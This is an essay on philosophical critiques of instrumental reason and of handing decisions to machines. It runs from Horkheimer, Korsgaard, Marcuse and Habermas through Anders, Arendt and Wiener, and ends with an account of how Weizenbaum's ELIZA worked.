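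Horkheimer found this position in the work of the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said that ethical judgments have no property like truth, but also that he would see horrible things as horrible. Horkheimer admired Russell's "courage of inconsistency", because he thought a consistent Russell would have to call the evil he saw an illusion. This doesn't follow, because an illusion involves a false belief, and if ethical judgments express feelings, horror at a massacre is not a false belief about it. Russell was still uneasy with his position, and wrote late in life that he could not refute the arguments for subjective values, but could not believe that wanton cruelty was wrong only because he disliked it.

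Suppose one of the industrialists planning the coup cares nothing for its victims. A Humean can vote against him, organise a strike or take up arms, but cannot show that he is mistaken if he has his facts right. Horkheimer wants to say that the industrialist is mistaken, whether or not he would ever admit it, and so needs an account of what makes an end right or wrong.

### The missing order

Horkheimer never said what reason should aim at. He describes the old systems of objective reason with sympathy, but concedes that their concepts sound mythological today, and he had already written in *The End of Reason* that none of the categories of rationalism had survived. *The Concept of Enlightenment* is harsher. It treats the universal concepts of Plato and Aristotle as reflections of Athens, where free men were equal and women, children and slaves were inferior. Given this view, Horkheimer could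 hardly tell readers to go back to Aristotle for their aims.

Horkheimer was aware of the gap. While turning the lectures into a book, he wrote to his friend Friedrich Pollock, in a letter that Schmidt quotes, that what mattered was a "positive dialectical doctrine" he had yet to write, not an English version of thoughts he had already worked out.

Habermas later objected that Horkheimer and Adorno attack reason so broadly that they leave no rational basis for their own critique. Others have read *Dialectic of Enlightenment* more sympathetically. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998), for example, accepts their stated aim of preparing a positive idea of enlightenment, free from domination.

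Horkheimer and Adorno's method was a kind of criticism that they called determinate negation, after Hegel. The critic compares a particular institution with what it claims to be, rather than with a perfect order. If a court promises equal justice but acquits mainly those who can afford a good lawyer, it fails by its own standard. But the method works only where someone has made such a promise, and the regimes that worried Horkheimer most had never promised justice. Horkheimer and Adorno themselves observe that the Nazi leaders no longer defended their atrocities as the result of objective laws, and talked of mission and fate instead.

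Suffering gave Horkheimer another possible starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1933 he called the striving for happiness a natural fact that needs no justification. In notes from the late 1960s he denied that anyone could form a positive conception of the good, but allowed that one could define it as the attempt to abolish evil. This is easier to defend than a rational order of the universe. But it is also close to Hume's view, since it begins with what people feel, and an industrialist without compassion can ignore it just as easily.

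### Dewey and the burning house

Horkheimer also attacked pragmatism, the American philosophy of William James and John Dewey. He thought pragmatists accepted reason as an instrument for purposes that came from elsewhere. The German sociologist Hans Joas argued in *Pragmatism and Social Theory* (1993) that the Frankfurt exiles had badly misread the pragmatists, especially Dewey.

Dewey did not take ends as given. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he retold a comic story by the English essayist Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners touch the roasted pigs, burn their fingers, lick them and like the taste. After that, whenever they want pork, they build a house, put pigs in it and set it on fire. Dewey pointed out that this is absurd only if the value of an end depends partly on the means. People who notice that they lose a house each time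 they eat pork may look for another way to cook it, or decide that they do not want it so much.

If this is how people reason, the second line of Horkheimer's argument is wrong. The owners can reconsider the pork by finding out what getting it involves and what else they care about, without needing a third, higher aim. Horkheimer could answer that they must already care about houses, and that Dewey's inquiry compares the values people have without showing that any of them are sound. That is a reasonable doubt about Dewey, but it is different from the charge that he never examined ends, and Joas is right about that charge.

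Wright (2020) describes the exchanges in New York between Horkheimer and Sidney Hook, a student of Dewey's, as tense and full of missed opportunities, although the Frankfurt School and the pragmatists had a good deal in common.

### Korsgaard on taking the means

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in Kant's tradition, attacks the idea of purely instrumental reason without relying on history. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argues that nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also norms directing them to adopt certain ends. If she is right, "take the means to your ends" cannot be the only principle of practical reason.

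Korsgaard's argument in *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) depends on the difference between being irrational and being mistaken. She imagines someone who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. This person has a fact wrong, but nothing is wrong with her will. To be irrational, she would have to violate a principle by her own judgment. Korsgaard says that if nobody could do that, the principle would merely describe how people behave, not prescribe how they ought to.

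To expand on a visit to the dentist that Korsgaard also mentions, suppose a woman wants to keep a bad tooth and knows that only a filling on Tuesday will save it. When the day comes, she stays at home because she is afraid of the drill. Most people would call this irrational. But if her end is whatever she wants most at the time, then her end on Tuesday is to avoid the drill, and staying at home is a good means to it. The same reasoning would excuse anything she did. She acts irrationally only if saving the tooth is still her end while she wants something else more. On Korsgaard's view, this makes sense only if there is a norm about ends, in this case a reason for the woman to save the tooth that does not depend on how she feels on Tuesday.

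Horkheimer used his warning about dictators to argue that reason confined to means leads to something terrible. Korsgaard gives his critique a better foundation by arguing that reason cannot be confined to means at all, because a person who gives up every norm about ends also loses the "ought" about means. For example, the industrialist who says it would be foolish not to seize power is already relying on a norm.

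But she does not bring back objective reason, because she also rejects the view that norms are simply facts for reason to discover, and traces their authority to the agent's own autonomy. The argument about means also does not establish which ends anyone should adopt, so showing that the industrialist's ends are wrong would take a further argument.

Other philosophers doubt that she has shown even this much. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that people need not take the means to everything they desire, but he thinks that intending an end is enough to require them to take the means to it. Suppose a smoker believes he ought to stop but has firmly decided to smoke tonight. If he knows he must buy cigarettes before the shop closes at nine and makes no move to do so, he is inconsistent, even though he thinks his end is a bad one.

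Finlay (2009), in *Against all reason?*, denies that there is any such norm, which would leave Korsgaard's argument without its starting point. The norm would have to be one that people could reasonably be expected to follow but could also break, and he finds no version that meets both conditions. In its place he offers an account based on desires. A Humean who accepts it can still say that the woman ought to see a dentist, meaning roughly that this is what it takes to get something she wants.

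The dispute affects how one describes a program such as the General Problem Solver. If "ought" only describes what someone's goals require, a program that works out the steps to a goal does everything instrumental reasoning involves. If Korsgaard is right, the program does not follow the instrumental principle, because it cannot break it. When it chooses a useless step, it does so because of a bad entry in its table or a fault in its circuits, which is more like mistaking vinegar for vodka than being afraid of the drill.

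## Marcuse and Habermas on government by technique

Horkheimer wrote mostly about what people believe reason can do. Herbert Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas, also of the Frankfurt School, wrote about governments, armies and companies that act on the belief that reason only finds means. Both thought such institutions turn political questions into technical ones. They disagreed about whether technology itself was at fault, and so about the remedy.

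### Marcuse on efficiency

Marcuse had worked with Horkheimer in exile and stayed in the United States after the war. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) argued that people in rich industrial societies surrender their own thinking to the productive system because it "delivers the goods". He also argued that technical reason already has a political purpose, the control of nature and of people, and is not a neutral tool that any government can use for any purpose.

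*Marcuse or Habermas* (Feenberg, 1996) reconstructs an argument about efficiency from Marcuse's writings on Weber. In the abstract, efficiency is a ratio between inputs and outputs, and it means the same under capitalism, communism or in an Amazonian tribe. But to use it, somebody has to decide what counts as an input, an output or waste.

Suppose one hospital keeps hip patients for six days at £300 a day, or £1,800 each. Another sends them home after four days, at a cost of £1,200, and a relative then spends 40 hours nursing each patient. The arithmetic is correct whether we count only the hospital's money, which makes the second hospital a third cheaper, or add the relative's time at £20 an hour, which makes its approach more expensive, at £2,000 per patient.

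This supports the modest claim that every working measure of efficiency contains a choice about what to count. It doesn't show that the choice must favour the powerful, since a ministry could start counting relatives' hours and keep the same arithmetic. Marcuse often wrote as if he had shown the stronger claim. Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, complains that Marcuse blurs the difference between science and politics when he calls science "political", even though Marcuse is right that science can only be understood in its social setting.

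### The war game at RAND

Marcuse's most vivid example comes from the newsletter of the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force. It described a war game called SAFE, in which a Blue team and a Red team sat around maps in separate rooms. Each team might include a physicist, an engineer and an economist, and each received a budget and a policy statement with its objective. In the newsletter's example, Blue had to deter Red by keeping a force that could strike back, and Red had to achieve superiority. The teams bought weapons from a menu of about seventy items on the wall. To measure how well their forces would do, a game director could start a war without warning. When the game reached 1972, the two teams had coffee and cake together.

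Marcuse wrote that guilt has no place in this world, because "the calculus takes care of conscience." He wrote that people who identify with the whole they defend can make mistakes but cannot do wrong. By that standard, a player who loses several cities has only made the mistake of buying the wrong missiles.

The passage mentions no computer. The players did their own calculations with a 66-page rule book, and Marcuse would have made the same complaint if a machine had done them.

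A newsletter's jokes are weak evidence about the consciences of the people who played, and a planner might well play such a game to prevent a war. RAND defended the game by saying that planners could gain experience without the fearful consequences of a real mistake. Marcuse has better evidence in the newsletter's admission that SAFE could not effectively include negotiation. He was grateful for this. Blue could work out what Red would probably buy, but the two teams had no way to reach an agreement. Habermas built a theory on this difference between predicting what others will do and reaching agreement with them.

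### Work and interaction

Habermas, who died in March 2026, was Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Horkheimer found him too radical and suggested that Adorno dismiss him, but Habermas took over Horkheimer's chair in 1964. His main essay on technology, "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), was a reply to Marcuse.

In the lecture *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, Habermas (1968) defines work and interaction, the terms he relied on. Work is any instrumental or strategic action, in which someone chooses means to a given goal. Interaction is a relationship between at least two people under norms that they all understand and regard as binding. Digging a well is work, and it fails if the well is dry. Neighbours interact when they settle who may draw water from the well, and their settlement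 fails if people break it or stop thinking it fair.

Technical questions belong to work and ask how to reach a goal. Practical questions belong to interaction and ask which norms people should live by. ("Practical" has Aristotle's sense here and doesn't mean handy.)

Habermas thought governments had begun to lose sight of practical questions. Since the late nineteenth century they had needed to intervene constantly to keep capitalist economies stable, so politics had become a matter of preventing breakdowns, "just to keep the system going." This was a technical task that needed no public debate. Debate might get in the way, because citizens could ask whether the system was worth keeping. Citizens received rising incomes, more leisure and an occasional vote between rival teams of leaders.

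Science and technology supplied the justification. Growth depends on technical progress, and progress seems to follow laws of its own, so a government can say it has no choice. Habermas called this technocratic consciousness and considered it false, because social interests still determine the direction and pace of research. He also thought it harder to attack than older ideologies. Critics could hold nineteenth-century liberals to their promise of a fair exchange between worker and employer, but a government that promises only to keep things running offers no picture of a good life, so they have little to measure it against.

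### Experts and politicians

In one essay, Habermas distinguished three ways in which politicians and experts can divide a decision between them, which he called the decisionistic, technocratic and pragmatistic models. Sager (2007) dates the essay to 1963 in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*. A health ministry, for example, might have to decide whether to close a small maternity ward in a mountain valley. The ward costs £2 million a year, and the nearest large hospital is better equipped but fifty minutes away.

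Under the decisionistic model, which Habermas found in Weber, politicians choose the ends and experts find the means. The minister decides that the valley will keep its ward and tells her officials to staff it as cheaply as they can. She does not have to justify spending the £2 million there, because this model treats values as subjective and beyond argument. Voters can approve of her or dismiss her. Instead of deciding herself, she might commission a survey and do what most people want, but that also takes their opinions as fixed.

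Under the technocratic model, the minister signs what the experts have decided. Her officials report that no maternity ward with fewer than 500 births a year can be safe within the budget, so this one, with 310, must close. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such supposed constraints *Sachzwänge*, or objective necessities. But somebody chose the budget, and calling a ward "safe" involves an unstated decision about how much extra risk on a longer journey is acceptable in return for less risk on the ward.

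Habermas favoured the pragmatistic model, in which experts, politicians and the public correct one another. Under this model, families point out that the officials counted deaths in hospital but left out births in ambulances in January. The officials recalculate and find that the large hospital's advantage is smaller but still there. Some families who had wanted the ward whatever the consequences change their minds after seeing the figures on emergencies. Everyone settles on a clinic run by midwives for ordinary births, with early transfer for risky ones, which nobody had proposed at the start. They revise their ends as they learn about the means, much as Dewey said the owners of the burned house should. Habermas credited Dewey with the idea but thought Dewey had taken a healthy public debate for granted.

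A ministry makes hundreds of such decisions, and the people with time for meetings are not a fair sample of those affected. Some evidence also suggests that experts do well when left to work on their own. Sager used a written survey of the Swiss cantons to compare arrangements of this kind in alcohol prevention. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate policies, and administrators with strong links to scientists did best overall. This is evidence against the view that technocrats govern badly, but it hardly bears on Habermas's complaint, because the survey rated policies and services and did not measure whether citizens had any part in choosing them.

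### A project of the whole species

Marcuse hoped that a freer society would create a new science and technology, which would treat nature as another subject and bring out its possibilities instead of laying it waste. Habermas thought this a romantic myth. He followed the German anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, who held that tools take over the functions of the body one after another. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, gives the examples of hammers, which add to the strength of the arm, and washing machines, which replace the work of the hands. Any society would want such things, so technology is a "project of the human species as a whole", not of capitalism in particular. Nor can engineers treat nature as another subject, since they can't ask a river for its consent before diverting it.

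On this view, people have a permanent and legitimate interest in technical control, but control should not replace agreement. Habermas (1968), in *The Idea of the Theory of Knowledge as Social Theory*, made a similar point against Marx. He argued that labour and machinery free people from the force of nature, but that people become free of one another's power only when their institutions rest on "communication free from domination". Technical progress does not bring that about by itself, since a tyrant could own a fully automatic factory.

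Feenberg replies that Marcuse wanted engineers to recognise that natural things have potentialities of their own and to design accordingly, not to talk to nature. A farmer who rotates crops to keep the soil fertile does something similar. Habermas could approve of the farmer and still describe crop rotation as control, so part of the disagreement is about words. But Marcuse and Habermas did disagree about whether better designs would express a new kind of technical reason or apply the old kind to different goals.

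### Reason in argument

Horkheimer had left open how reason could judge ends once people stopped believing that the world had a rational order. The older Frankfurt writers tended to look to modern art for what instrumental reason left out. As the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Habermas and the Light of Reason* observes, it was doubtful whether art could supply it, or whether these writers had found reason at work in any actual institution.

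Habermas looked for it in ordinary conversation. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he argued that a speaker who sincerely tries to reach an understanding makes claims that a listener may challenge, and accepts a duty to defend them with reasons. If an official tells the people of the valley that they ought to accept the closure, they can ask whether the figures are true, whether it is right for the valley to bear the loss, and whether the official means what she says. Communicative reason is the ability to settle such challenges by argument. An agreement is rational in this sense if people reach it because the reasons convince them, without threats or bribes, and no one affected is shut out.

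This lets people reason about ends without relying on Plato's or Aristotle's cosmic order. If the industrialists from the previous section plan a coup, Habermas would say it is wrong because their victims could never freely agree to it. But the procedure does not determine what people should agree on, and they may never agree. It also does not compel the industrialists, who can decline to argue. A follower of Hume will add that even a free agreement is only a fact about what people have come to want. Habermas has to show that agreement under fair conditions has an authority that wanting something lacks, and this is the most disputed part of his theory.

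He also used communicative reason against his teachers. In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985) he charged that the critique in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* undermines itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Horkheimer and Adorno claim that reason has become an instrument of domination through and through.
2. They offer reasons for this claim and expect readers to find them convincing.
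3. If the claim covers all reasoning, it covers theirs, and readers have no more cause to trust it than any other attempt at domination.
4. If their own reasoning is an exception, then reason is more than an instrument of domination, and the claim is false.

Habermas chose the second way out. He thought his teachers, Horkheimer and Adorno, had mistaken one kind of reason for the whole of reason. The charge is fair to their most sweeping sentences. If those sentences are right, Horkheimer and Adorno's own reasoning is unreliable too, though their conclusion may still be true. They can also answer that they were describing what reason had become, and that they wrote in the hope of changing it.

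### Computers in government

Feenberg objects that Habermas, by treating technology as neutral within its proper sphere, gives critics no reason to examine the decisions designers make there, even though those decisions favour some people over others. Feenberg also notes that the index of *The Theory of Communicative Action* does not contain the word "technology".

Suppose a benefits office uses a program to check each claimant's yearly form. If a form is missing, the program can either stop payments until it arrives or keep paying until an official looks into the case. If 1,000 forms are missing and 900 of them belong to people who are still entitled to benefits, the first setting wrongly cuts off 900 people, while the second keeps paying 100 people who should get nothing. A programmer may choose between the two in an afternoon and think of the choice as a technical detail.

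Oraldi defends Habermas in part. He argues that Habermas was wrong to treat technology as only technical reasoning. People can have a lasting interest in controlling their surroundings while particular devices serve particular groups, and a follower of Habermas can still criticise the devices. This repair seems right, but it moves the boundary Habermas drew. The missing form raises a practical question within a technical system, so citizens would have to argue about the program's settings as well as the law it administers.

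Marcuse's view implies that the office needs a different machine, designed for the people who depend on it. It might continue payments by default and let claimants see and correct their records. Marcuse didn't specify how such a machine would work, though, and his models for a new technology came from surrealist art.

Habermas's remedy is to limit what machines decide. A computer may calculate what each claimant is due under rules that citizens have settled, but it should not choose the rules. This limit would hold however accurate the computer became. Even if a program perfectly predicted what citizens would agree on after a full debate, they would not have agreed to anything, just as a perfect election forecast puts nobody in office. To someone who only wants good rules, Habermas would answer that people have an interest in taking part in the decisions on which their lives depend, and that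 a government can satisfy them as consumers without meeting that interest.

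## Anders, Arendt and Wiener on handing decisions to machines

Habermas wanted citizens to settle the rules that a computer applies. But a computer can produce a terrible result by following agreed rules, and someone then has to take responsibility for it. Günther Anders, Hannah Arendt and Norbert Wiener all wrote about officials who would rather avoid such responsibility. None of them belonged to the Frankfurt School, though they shared some of its worries.

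### Anders and the general

Anders fled Germany in 1933, spent fourteen years in the United States, and settled in Vienna in 1950. He thought people had begun to feel ashamed in front of their own products, because engineers design a machine for its task and nobody designs a human being. He called this Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave fire to mankind. *Über prometheische Scham*, the first essay of *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), illustrates it with a story about General Douglas MacArthur.

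Early in the Korean War, the story goes, MacArthur proposed measures that might have started a third world war. His superiors took the decision away from him and gave it to an "electric brain". They fed it data about the American and enemy economies, and after a few seconds it classed the war as a loss-making business. MacArthur's career was over, and he became head of an office-machine company. Anders suggests that he wanted revenge, since it was the only place where he could give orders to machines, but admits that this part may be "philosophy fiction".

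He calls the rest an open secret and names no source. MacArthur did join Remington Rand, which sold computers, and President Truman did dismiss him in April 1951. But Simpson (1966), an American army officer, attributes the dismissal to a conflict between two national policies, an explanation that doesn't depend on a computer, and says that MacArthur had promoted his own policy in public while still holding his command. Truman also defended the dismissal in a broadcast, so he seems to have answered for the decision himself rather than left it to a machine. Some writers still repeat the story as history, as the Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* does, but it is safer to read it as a parable.

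In the parable, officials consult the machine because they want an objective answer and believe that only an object can give one. The machine works only with quantities, so they enter deaths and ruined countries as profits or losses, and they never ask whether the war would be just. According to Anders, people's competence to decide then no longer counts, because they calculate worse than the machine, and neither does any problem that nobody can calculate. He makes the point with a pun on the German words *rechnen* ("to calculate") and *unzurechnungsfähig* ("not responsible for one's actions").

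The machine's answer happened to be more humane than MacArthur's plan, and Anders grants that it may have saved mankind. He still calls the episode the worst defeat mankind had ever inflicted on itself, because people had put such a question to a thing and waited for its answer. If the machine had approved the plan, MacArthur would have attacked only with its permission. Anders's objection is that people ought not to hand such a decision to a machine, and better predictions would not answer it.

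Anders returns to the subject in his essay on the atomic bomb. He writes that computers "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while people wash their hands of it (as translated in the Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism*). A forbidden act becomes merely an incorrect one, like a bad move in chess. Because the machine can weigh only finite amounts, its users have to give human life a finite value, which a large enough gain will outweigh.

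However, responsibility cannot literally pass to a computer, because somebody still has to justify relying on it, as with the parole board's risk score. Anders could accept this, since people who disclaim responsibility may still be guilty. He complains that nobody feels guilty any more. He adds that this can happen without computers, and quotes a proverb from Molussia, a country he invented: "Dirt divided by a thousand is clean." When an organisation divides a monstrous job among thousands of people, each can do one step conscientiously and never see the whole.

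Anders also warned against saying that "we" built the bomb or that mankind is committing suicide, because such talk gives an alibi to the few people who control the weapons. His own verdict on the MacArthur affair, that mankind had degraded itself, is open to the same objection, since even in the parable particular officials decided to consult the machine. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, makes a related criticism from a Marxist position, arguing that Anders loses sight of capitalism and class because he blames mechanisation and a failing common to all human beings.

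Anders called the common failing the Promethean gap. People can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot imagine what it would do, and they can kill hundreds of thousands but cannot mourn that many. He hoped that people could train their moral imagination to catch up. Maschewski and Nosthoff (2018), in *Passivität im Kostüm der Aktivität*, point out that recent critics of algorithms ask for the same thing, mostly without mentioning him.

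### Arendt on the problem-solvers

Arendt, who was married to Anders until 1937, also thought that good judgment depended on imagination. Her essay "Lying in Politics" (1971) is about the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, which newspapers began publishing that June. Many of the planners in it had come from universities and research institutes and were proud of their skill in game theory and systems analysis. Arendt called them problem-solvers and wrote that they calculated rather than judged, and that a reader sometimes had the impression that a computer had been let loose in Southeast Asia. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Lying and Politics* summarises her argument as being that they trusted their theories so much that when facts contradicted them, they concluded that the facts must be wrong.

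For example, in a March 1965 memo in the Pentagon Papers, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, divided the American aims in Vietnam into percentages: 70% to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20% to keep territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better and freer life.

Arendt took her alternative from Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which is partly about taste. Someone who calls a rose beautiful expects other people to agree, although she cannot prove to them that it is beautiful. To test her judgment, she has to set aside whatever is peculiar to her, such as having grown the rose herself, and consider how it would look to anyone else. Kant called this an enlarged way of thinking.

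Arendt extended Kant's idea from roses and poems to politics. In *Truth and Politics*, she describes forming an opinion by calling to mind the standpoints of people who are absent. The more standpoints a person considers, the better the opinion. This does not mean counting how many people hold each view or simply adopting their feelings. In lectures of the 1960s, Arendt gave the example of someone who looks at a slum dwelling and imagines how it would feel to have to live there. A resident who has long been used to the place may see it differently, and the observer does not have to adopt that view.

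On this account, calculation cannot replace judgment because the two get their authority in different ways. Nine minus five is four whether or not anyone agrees. Someone making a political judgment appeals for the agreement of the people who will have to live with the decision, and the judgment deserves their agreement only if the person making it has considered how things look to them. McNaughton could have raised the share of the South Vietnamese from 10% to 30%, and his sums might have come out differently. But the new figure would still have measured how much they mattered to Washington, not how the war looked from a village that American aircraft were about to bomb.

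Considering other people's standpoints also matters for accountability. People can ask someone who has judged in this way whose standpoint she left out, and she has to answer for herself. Arendt reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and said in his defence that he had obeyed orders. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described him as almost unable to look at anything from another person's standpoint. Historians have since found evidence that he was a more convinced Nazi than she believed, so he may be a poor example of mere thoughtlessness.

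An obvious reply to "Lying in Politics" is that the planners calculated badly. Suppose a planner gives victory a value of 100, defeat −80 and staying out −10. If he puts the chance of victory at 70%, the expected utility of fighting is 70 − 24 = 46, so he fights. If the true chance is 20%, it is 20 − 64 = −44, and he should have stayed out. His method was sound, but his probability was wrong. Arendt's own evidence supports this objection, because she stressed that the intelligence agencies had often been right. In 1964 the CIA told President Johnson that if South Vietnam and Laos fell, no other country in the region would quickly follow, except possibly Cambodia. Planners who ignore such reports are calculating badly by any competent statistician's standards.

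The objection is right about why the planners expected to win, but it does not address whether they should have wanted to. At a 95% chance of victory, the same sum gives 95 − 4 = 91, so the corrected calculation supports the war more strongly than the original did. A defender of calculation can add a large negative number for dead villagers, but Arendt would ask where the number came from and whether anyone had thought about the villagers before choosing it. This is her better argument, but she weakened it by relying so much on the planners' failed predictions, which a better calculator might have avoided.

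Arendt's own account also has a gap, because the judging she describes can take place in one person's head, even though she valued public debate. A planner in Washington who tries to imagine himself in a Vietnamese village may imagine villagers grateful for American help, and thinking harder may not correct him. Habermas's remedy was to let the people concerned speak for themselves.

### Wiener on speed and literal obedience

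Wiener did not object to machines that find means to ends. He began his December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), by rejecting the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. The checkers program that Samuel wrote could beat him after ten to twenty hours of practice, using tactics he had not foreseen.

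His argument has four steps:

1. A machine that learns finds its own way to its goal, so its makers cannot foresee everything it will do.
2. It works much faster than people think, so it may finish before anyone has understood what it is doing.
3. It pursues the goal as they stated it, even where the statement differs from what they meant.
4. A mistake in the statement may therefore do its damage before anyone can correct it, so people must be sure of the purpose before they start the machine.

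For the third step, Wiener turned to stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. Suppose, with invented figures, that the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 8,000. An owner who checks the warehouse every week finds at most 14,000 unsold bottles, while one who waits 180 days finds 360,000. If the factory ran ten times as fast and sales stayed the same, the unsold stock would pass 360,000 in four days. The instruction is equally bad in every case, but the damage depends on how fast the factory runs and how long it takes someone to notice.

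An off switch is only part of a solution, because the owner also needs to know when to press it. Wiener compared lacking this knowledge to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients strong enough to stand fall over because their muscles no longer signal their position.

Wiener worried most about war. He argued that engineers could not train a machine for nuclear war on real examples, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to use a war game, and if the game's scoring did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. Writers on AI risk have often quoted this warning.

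Wiener says that machines obey too literally, but he also compares them to a clever Greek slave who ends up running his Roman master's life, because complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. These two fears are compatible if a machine can be literal about its goal and inventive about the means. The checkers program's goal of winning was fixed, but its author could not predict how it would win.

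Human subordinates misunderstand orders too, and Wiener expected trouble whenever two agencies essentially foreign to each other tried to work towards a common purpose. But a human apprentice told to fetch water stops when the tub is full because he knows what people want water for, while the enchanted broom in the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice keeps fetching it.

Wiener's advice to be sure of the purpose in advance is hard to follow because, as Dewey's story of the roast pork suggests, people often learn what they want by seeing what they lose in getting it. The factory owner may not have known that he cared about stock levels until the warehouse was full. Wiener's remarks about feedback suggest a better rule, which is to run the machine slowly enough, or stop it often enough, for people to change their minds.

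### Dividing the work

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) Wiener argued that people should "render unto man the things which are man's" and give the computer what belongs to the computer. He thought computers were fast and accurate, while the brain's chief advantage was that it could handle vague, imperfectly defined ideas. He expected people who wanted machines to do their thinking for them to be disappointed. In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he wrote that the future would be "not a comfortable hammock" but a harder struggle against the limits of human intelligence.

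In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Bruce Buchanan (1976), a Stanford computer scientist who helped to develop MYCIN, asked how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output. He answered that it should display its line of reasoning and let people question its assumptions. He preferred this to Weizenbaum's call for scientists to give up some research altogether. Such an explanation would help a doctor with an hour to choose a drug, but not an officer with three minutes to decide whether a radar signal is a missile, because the officer could not read it in time.

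Most of Wiener's 1960 argument would not apply to a war machine whose designers had stated the country's purpose perfectly and which ran slowly enough for people to follow every step and stop it. Anders would object just as strongly to this machine if the government had promised to obey its answer. Arendt would ask whether anyone had considered the war from the standpoint of the people on the other side, since even a perfectly stated national purpose might leave them out.

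Wiener shared some of Anders's and Arendt's concerns. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he tied the evaluation of human purposes to ethics, so he did not think that stating a purpose clearly was enough to make it acceptable. He also described the "gadget worshipper", who likes machines partly because he can blame them for a dangerous decision. Wiener compared this to issuing a few blank cartridges to a firing squad so that each soldier can believe he did not fire a fatal shot.

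## Weizenbaum's claim that machine intelligence is alien to human affairs

Wiener's gadget worshipper trusts machines partly because he can blame them. Weizenbaum knew that ELIZA, a program he had written, understood nothing, and he worried about people who trusted it because they felt it understood them.

### How ELIZA worked

People used ELIZA through a typewriter connected to a large computer at MIT. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained that the program looked for keywords in what the user typed and applied rules to rearrange the words around them. The keywords and rules came from a separate list, which he called a script. His best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by repeating their statements back to them.

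The script had two main kinds of rule. A decomposition rule cuts a sentence into numbered parts, and a reassembly rule builds a reply from some of those parts and some stock words. In the paper's sample conversation, the user types "My mother takes care of me." Weizenbaum printed the script as an appendix, so a reader can work out how the program got its reply:

1. The program looks up each word in turn. It changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", which gives "your mother takes care of you". "My" is also the only keyword in the sentence. "Mother" is not a keyword, but the script labels it as a family word.
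2. The first decomposition rule for "my" looks for "your" with a family word somewhere after it. The sentence fits, so "mother" becomes part 4 and "takes care of you" becomes part 5.
3. Four reassembly rules go with this pattern, and the program uses them in rotation. It used "Tell me more about your family" the last time the user mentioned her mother. Next on the list is "Who else in your family", followed by part 5.
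4. The program prints "Who else in your family takes care of you".

If the user had typed "My mother died last week" instead, the same rules would have produced "Who else in your family died last week".

The reply that seems most insightful comes at the end of the conversation. The user types "Bullies", and the program responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. "Bullies" is not in the script, so the program found no keyword and used a rearranged copy of her earlier sentence about the boyfriend, which it had saved for such cases.

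Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing about the world without looking foolish. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. People talking to ELIZA make the same assumption, and so supply the understanding that the program lacks. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum did not intend ELIZA as a chatbot.

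In 1966 Weizenbaum still treated understanding as something programmers might add. He wrote that the real test was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what they were told, and that ELIZA discarded most of its input. He wanted a later version to gather information about the user and draw inferences from it. If a man said he was not married and later mentioned his wife, the program should guess that he was widowed or divorced.

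### Users and psychiatrists

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum warned that people were basing more and more important decisions on computer output, and that ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility." Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he listed three reactions to ELIZA that had shocked him, which Asia Times quotes.

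Some psychiatrists thought DOCTOR could grow into an almost fully automatic form of therapy. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, had worked with Weizenbaum for a time. Colby also had a therapy program of his own. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) introduced the method to other psychiatrists in *A computer method of psychotherapy*. In a passage that EMHIC Global reprints, they predicted that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. They also expected that human therapists would not lose their jobs, because they would help to design and run the system.

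Weizenbaum was also startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He concluded that even brief exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." Later writers coined the term "ELIZA effect" for the habit of reading understanding into a computer's words.

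In *Schlecht gealtert* ("badly aged"), a critical rereading of the book, the Swiss historian Sarasin (2022) objects that Weizenbaum gave no evidence of delusion. He also finds Weizenbaum's surprise slightly feigned, because Weizenbaum had designed the program to imitate a therapist and, as a professor, had lent it the prestige of science.

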